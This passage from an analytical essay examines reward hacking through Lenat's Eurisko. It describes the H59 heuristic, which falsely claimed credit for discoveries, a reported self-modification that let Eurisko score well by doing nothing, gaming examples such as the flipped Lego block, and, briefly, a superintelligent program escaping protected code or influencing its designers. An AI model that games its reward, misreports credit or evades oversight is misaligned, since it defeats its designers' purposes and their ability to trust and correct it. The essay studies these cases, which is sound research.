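| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | yes | the kitchen is worth 3 and the other two rooms only 2.5 |

A designer can therefore leave out a room or ignore small differences between rooms and still have a safe proxy, but a slightly larger omission makes the proxy unsafe.

The main theorem applies to any environment with finitely many situations and actions, provided that the available policies include an open set. Roughly, this means that the program can adjust the probabilities of some policy slightly in every possible way. Under that condition, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same value or both rank all the policies identically, so any useful simplification of the true reward can be hacked.

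The robot example shows why small adjustments matter. The safe proxy in the first row stops being safe if the robot can choose at random whether to clean a room. If it cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else, it averages 0.5 under both rewards. If it always cleans only the kitchen, it earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward. The proxy therefore ranks the lazier policy higher, although its true reward is lower.

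The proof relies on total reward being a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each situation, multiplied by the reward for doing so. Each reward function is therefore like a flat slope over the space of possible behaviour. If two slopes point in different directions, some small step goes up one and down the other, and an open set of policies always has room for that step. Considering only policies that score nearly the best under the proxy doesn't prevent this, because that set still has room for small steps in every direction.

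The result changes if the program has only a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that every true reward then has an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward and does not rate them all equally. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that the original proof needed. If each policy is a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation, the points must not all lie on one line. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that an unhackable proxy exists. A designer may still write a hackable one, like two of the robot's four.

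Eurisko did not learn policies in this sense, so the theorem does not prove that its scores were hackable. The definition is still useful, because it requires only one pair that the score and true usefulness rank in opposite orders. H59 had a higher Worth than heuristics that made real discoveries, but it was less useful than any of them.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines a similar problem for simulations. A simulation is exploitable if one policy does better than another in the simulation but worse in reality. A finite list of policies gives less protection here, because the conditions that guarantee a safe proxy reward do not guarantee a safe simulation.

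Lenat's battle program simulated TCS, which was itself a rough simulation of war. If Eurisko's fleets had depended on a mistake in Lenat's program, they should have failed at the tournament, where people applied the real rules. They won, so their main advantages came from the rules of TCS.

Skalse and colleagues say that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked, because their definition counts reversals that no search is likely to meet. For example, a robot that learned to wash dishes might also be able to solve climate change, which its proxy would not reward, but it is very unlikely to discover how. They say their definition is arguably too strict and suggest ignoring reversals that make little difference to the true reward, or weighting reversals by how likely a search is to encounter them.

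*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw et al., 2025) gives a less strict definition. It considers only proxies that are correlated with the true reward, and it compares the policy that scores best under the proxy with a reference policy, such as the one already in use. Hacking occurs only if the first policy does worse than the reference policy under the true reward. A program that exploits a loophole but still does better than its predecessor under the true reward is therefore not hacking by this definition. Applying the definition to H59 would require comparing Eurisko's discoveries with and without it, and Lenat reports no such comparison.

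The theorem therefore gives good support to the premise that score and intention differ somewhere, but it does not establish that a search will reach a point where they differ, which the strong claim also requires.

### Whose intention makes something a loophole?

Lenat wanted Worth to reflect how useful a heuristic was. H59 gained Worth by changing the lists of discoverers, which defeated that purpose.

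Omohundro gives a simpler example of the same problem. A chess program might count its wins in a register, a small piece of memory. If its goal is to maximize the number in the register, it can increase it without playing chess. He argues that the problem disappears if the goal refers to what people want to happen in the world.

That remedy would have been hard to apply to Eurisko. The winner of a chess game doesn't depend on what the register contains, but Eurisko had no outside measure of how useful a heuristic was. It had to work this out from records of which heuristics had contributed to what, and H59 changed those records.

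The fleets, by contrast, went against other people's intentions but not Lenat's. He wrote that his goal was to win the tournament, not to break new ground in real warfare. Eurisko judged its fleets by whether they won simulated battles, and the winners went on to win real matches, so there was no important difference between the score and what he wanted.

| Person | What they wanted | Did the fleets provide it? |
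|---|---|---|
| Lenat | a tournament win and new discoveries by Eurisko | yes |
| The game's designers | rules that led to plausible fleets | no |
| The organisers | a contest without "bizarre" winners | no |
| A hypothetical naval planner | ideas for real ships | very few, in Lenat's opinion |

Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar difference of viewpoint. In one experiment, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it. This is a good sign to a researcher testing whether an algorithm can find ways to earn reward, but a failure to someone who wants the blocks stacked.

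Krakovna and colleagues contrast the Lego trick with Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised human experts and was pivotal in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Both solutions were unexpected and scored well. They place the two at opposite ends of a spectrum and say there is no objective way to draw a line between them.

Eurisko's fleets belong somewhere in the middle. Like Move 37, they were legal and won games for the person who used the program. Nobody changed the rules of Go after Move 37, but the TCS organisers changed theirs to remove the features Eurisko had used.

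A practical test is whether the person who set the goal still wants the result after learning how it works. Lenat kept the fleets but stopped H59, so by this test the fleets were a success and H59 was a failure, although both used loopholes.

Eurisko varied designs and kept those that won, and it had no information about what the game's designers had intended. If a naval planner had used the same program and rules to design real ships, the program could have produced the same fleet, which would have been a failure. The fleets are therefore good evidence that a search can find gaps in somebody else's rules, but they are not an example of a program defeating its own user's purpose.

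### Surprising results that were sound

Some of Eurisko's surprising results were genuine discoveries. The clearest example is the one about EQ and EQUAL, Lisp's fast and slow tests for sameness.

Eurisko started with separate units for the tests EQ and EQUAL and no recorded connection between them. It collected examples of each and correctly conjectured that EQ is a stricter version of EQUAL. A heuristic then suggested trying EQ first, and this change exposed the bug in Interlisp-D. Trying EQ first could not change the answer, since anything that passes EQ also passes EQUAL.

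Speed was a safe score for that change because the answers stayed the same, but it was less safe for what Eurisko tried next. One of its general heuristics was to replace a function, wherever possible, with a faster one that can often do the same job. From this it derived a rule to use EQ instead of EQUAL where possible. Lenat considered the rule valid, but when Eurisko replaced EQUAL with EQ in its own code, most of the changes introduced bugs.

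Two separate lists with the same contents pass EQUAL but fail EQ, so a program that uses the faster EQ gives a different answer. Eurisko found a similar shortcut in NCONC, which joins lists faster than APPEND but can alter one of the originals. It eventually defined a class of fast but dangerous functions, which Lenat thought was a useful concept for Lisp programmers. These functions score well on speed but may not do what the programmer wants.

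The chip project also produced both sound and unsound results. Lenat's team first searched designs systematically, which gave them an idea of how many there were. By luck, this search also found a compact three-dimensional flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit. When the team returned to heuristics, those about symmetry almost immediately led Eurisko to its two-function device, which computes NAND and OR.

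The device has seven parts: two small pieces of metal, four regions of treated silicon (two of each kind), and a central channel. When many devices are stacked together, neighbours share parts, so each device needs only one of each type. Lenat's team adopted it as the basic building block of their three-dimensional chips. But Eurisko's work on circuit design also produced the memory cell that works only on a Möbius strip.

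The criteria for chips left room for mistakes. A device was worth saving if it was better than existing ones in any respect, such as size, speed or power, even if it was slightly worse in others. The team relied on Gibbons, their expert, to work out how to build the interesting designs. Lenat says the chip searches took about ten times as much computing time as the fleet searches, but he does not report how many promising designs turned out to be useless.

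These results count against a careless version of the strong claim, that a search with an imperfect score will mostly produce loopholes. They are compatible with the weak claim, since Eurisko used the same methods to find the sound results and the unsound ones. They also show that surprise is a poor test of whether a result is a loophole. The faster EQUAL was a real improvement, but it surprised Lenat as much as the unhittable ship might surprise a Traveller player.

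### How much can two stories prove?

H59 and the fleets are two anecdotes from one researcher, who had an interest in making his program look clever. This matters less than it seems for the weak claim, because a claim about what can happen needs only one true example. Other researchers have also reported searches that found loopholes, in work unconnected to Lenat. Two anecdotes, however reliable, are almost no evidence for the strong claim.

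Lenat's regular reviews are another difficulty, because a person who picks out promising results is part of the search. This matters more for the fleets than for H59. Nobody understood H59 when its Worth approached the maximum, so Lenat's approval is unlikely to have raised it that high.

Another fair objection is that Lenat picked a game with unrealistic rules and expected this to help. In the model above, this means p was high, so success there is weak evidence about domains whose rules describe the world more accurately.

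Krakovna and colleagues answer a similar objection, that programs exploiting simulator bugs may be irrelevant to the real world because it has no such bugs. They argue that the underlying problem is a false assumption by the designer, and that real tasks contain those too. For example, someone who sets a program to improve traffic flow may assume that the routing system has no security holes. This is a good reason to expect some loopholes outside games, but not to expect them to be as common as they were in TCS. The objection does not apply to H59, because Lenat built Eurisko's scoring for his own use and had no reason to want gaps in it.

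The most serious weakness in the evidence is that nobody counted the searches that found no loopholes. Lenat reports that 500 hours of work on mathematics produced 11 valuable new heuristics and 7 useful new kinds of slot. He does not say how many heuristics were parasitic, so nobody can calculate how often Eurisko's highly rated heuristics were false successes.

Skalse and colleagues report that Pan and colleagues built proxy rewards by hand for nine reinforcement-learning settings, and that optimising the proxy led to reward hacking in five. Pan and colleagues were looking for reward hacking when they built these proxies, so the result doesn't show how often it happens with ordinary scores. But the other four settings had no reward hacking, which suggests that a search may behave well even with an imperfect score.

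### Did it help to have no common sense?

Lenat saw value in lacking common sense because he thought most human designers applied rules from real life to TCS and therefore arrived at the fleets the game's authors expected. If he is right, programs without common sense should be especially prone to finding loopholes.

The 1981 runner-up presumably had normal common sense and still designed a fleet much like Eurisko's, which is evidence against a simple version of this idea.

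A tournament with many players is also a kind of search. Suppose, for illustration, that common sense leads all but 1 player in 200 to a conventional fleet. Among 300 players, there is still a 78 per cent chance that at least one will bring something different. The knockout rounds then advance whichever fleets win, whether or not the game's designers intended such fleets. So even if common sense makes each player less likely to think of a loophole, a fleet that exploits one may still reach the final.

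Lenat's explanation, that Eurisko lacked preconceptions, works better for the special ships. He was slightly disappointed that no other entrant had brought small ships to guarantee a stalemate, as he had. A lifeboat that cannot win a battle is an odd ship to include in a fleet, and a ship for destroying lifeboats is even odder. But Eurisko found the lifeboat by accident in a simulated battle, so its advantage may have come as much from the number of battles it ran as from its lack of preconceptions.

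### Eurisko in arguments about AI risk

Victoria Krakovna, one of the researchers behind the DeepMind post, maintains a well-known list of programs that met their stated objectives in unintended ways. She writes in *Specification gaming examples in AI* that the category is somewhat vague but refers particularly to "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". The list had around 60 examples in 2020, according to the DeepMind post.

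Eurisko appears twice in a copy of the list *Specification Gaming Examples*. One entry, based on Johnson's article, describes a "game-playing agent" that falsely named itself as the author of valuable items. The heuristic that did this was H59, and neither Lenat nor Johnson says that it played games. The other entry says that Eurisko won its tournaments with loopholes such as a very large number of "stationary and defenseless ships". But the 1981 fleet was heavily armoured, and Lenat describes most of the 1982 ships as very fast.

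These mistakes do not affect the list's main purpose, which is to collect examples for other researchers. Krakovna and colleagues take the examples as evidence that a program can satisfy an objective in many ways without doing what its designer wanted. The list supports the weak claim very well, but it cannot show how common gaming is because it includes only cases of gaming.

In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014), Yampolskiy discusses Eurisko as an example of wireheading, which means triggering a reward directly instead of doing what normally earns it. The word comes from experiments in the 1950s in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate the reward centres of their own brains. Yampolskiy describes wireheading by machines as very rare, and both of his historical examples come from Eurisko.

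One of the examples is H59. In the other, Lenat sometimes arrived in the morning to find that Eurisko had stopped working overnight. It had changed its rules so that making no errors was as valuable as making discoveries, and then met the new goal by doing nothing. Yampolskiy credits the quotation that tells this story to Lenat's 1983 paper on Eurisko, but that paper does not contain it. Until someone finds the original, the story is much weaker evidence than H59.

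Yampolskiy expects protected code like Lenat's to work for programs less capable than people. He doubts that it would contain a superintelligent program, which might break through the protection, get help from someone else or influence its designers. Eurisko had full access to its own code before Lenat added the protected level, and nobody reports that it ever got past that level, but this doesn't settle whether a superintelligent program could.

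Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about advanced AI, has been interested in Eurisko for a different reason. He worries that a program able to improve itself might become far more capable before people know how to make it safe. In a mailing-list message, *Re: Creative AI Shortcut?*, Yudkowsky (1996) remarked that almost every popular account of AI mentioned Eurisko but that he could not find any details of how it worked. He later described it as perhaps the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built.

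LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, likewise introduces Eurisko as one of the first recursively self-improving systems, which improve their own ability to improve. It compares heuristics like H59 to viruses. But it also notes that people had to enter many new concepts and heuristics for each new subject, which greatly limited what Eurisko could do. H59 is better evidence about scoring than about runaway self-improvement, because its rise didn't make Eurisko more capable.

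Others doubt that more advanced programs would cheat in this way. Tomasik (2014), who writes about reducing suffering, suggests many agents may never fake their rewards, because some will be too simple to know how and others will be intelligent enough to see that doing so would not achieve what they currently value. He calls the argument speculative and says experiments may prove it wrong. Omohundro also expects advanced systems to protect their goals, apart from a few odd cases.

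H59 fits neither of Tomasik's groups, because it gained false credit with no sign that Eurisko understood how to fake a reward or considered doing so. Tomasik's argument may still hold for a program that checks each change to itself against its goals before accepting it, but Eurisko accepted changes first and judged them afterwards by their Worth.
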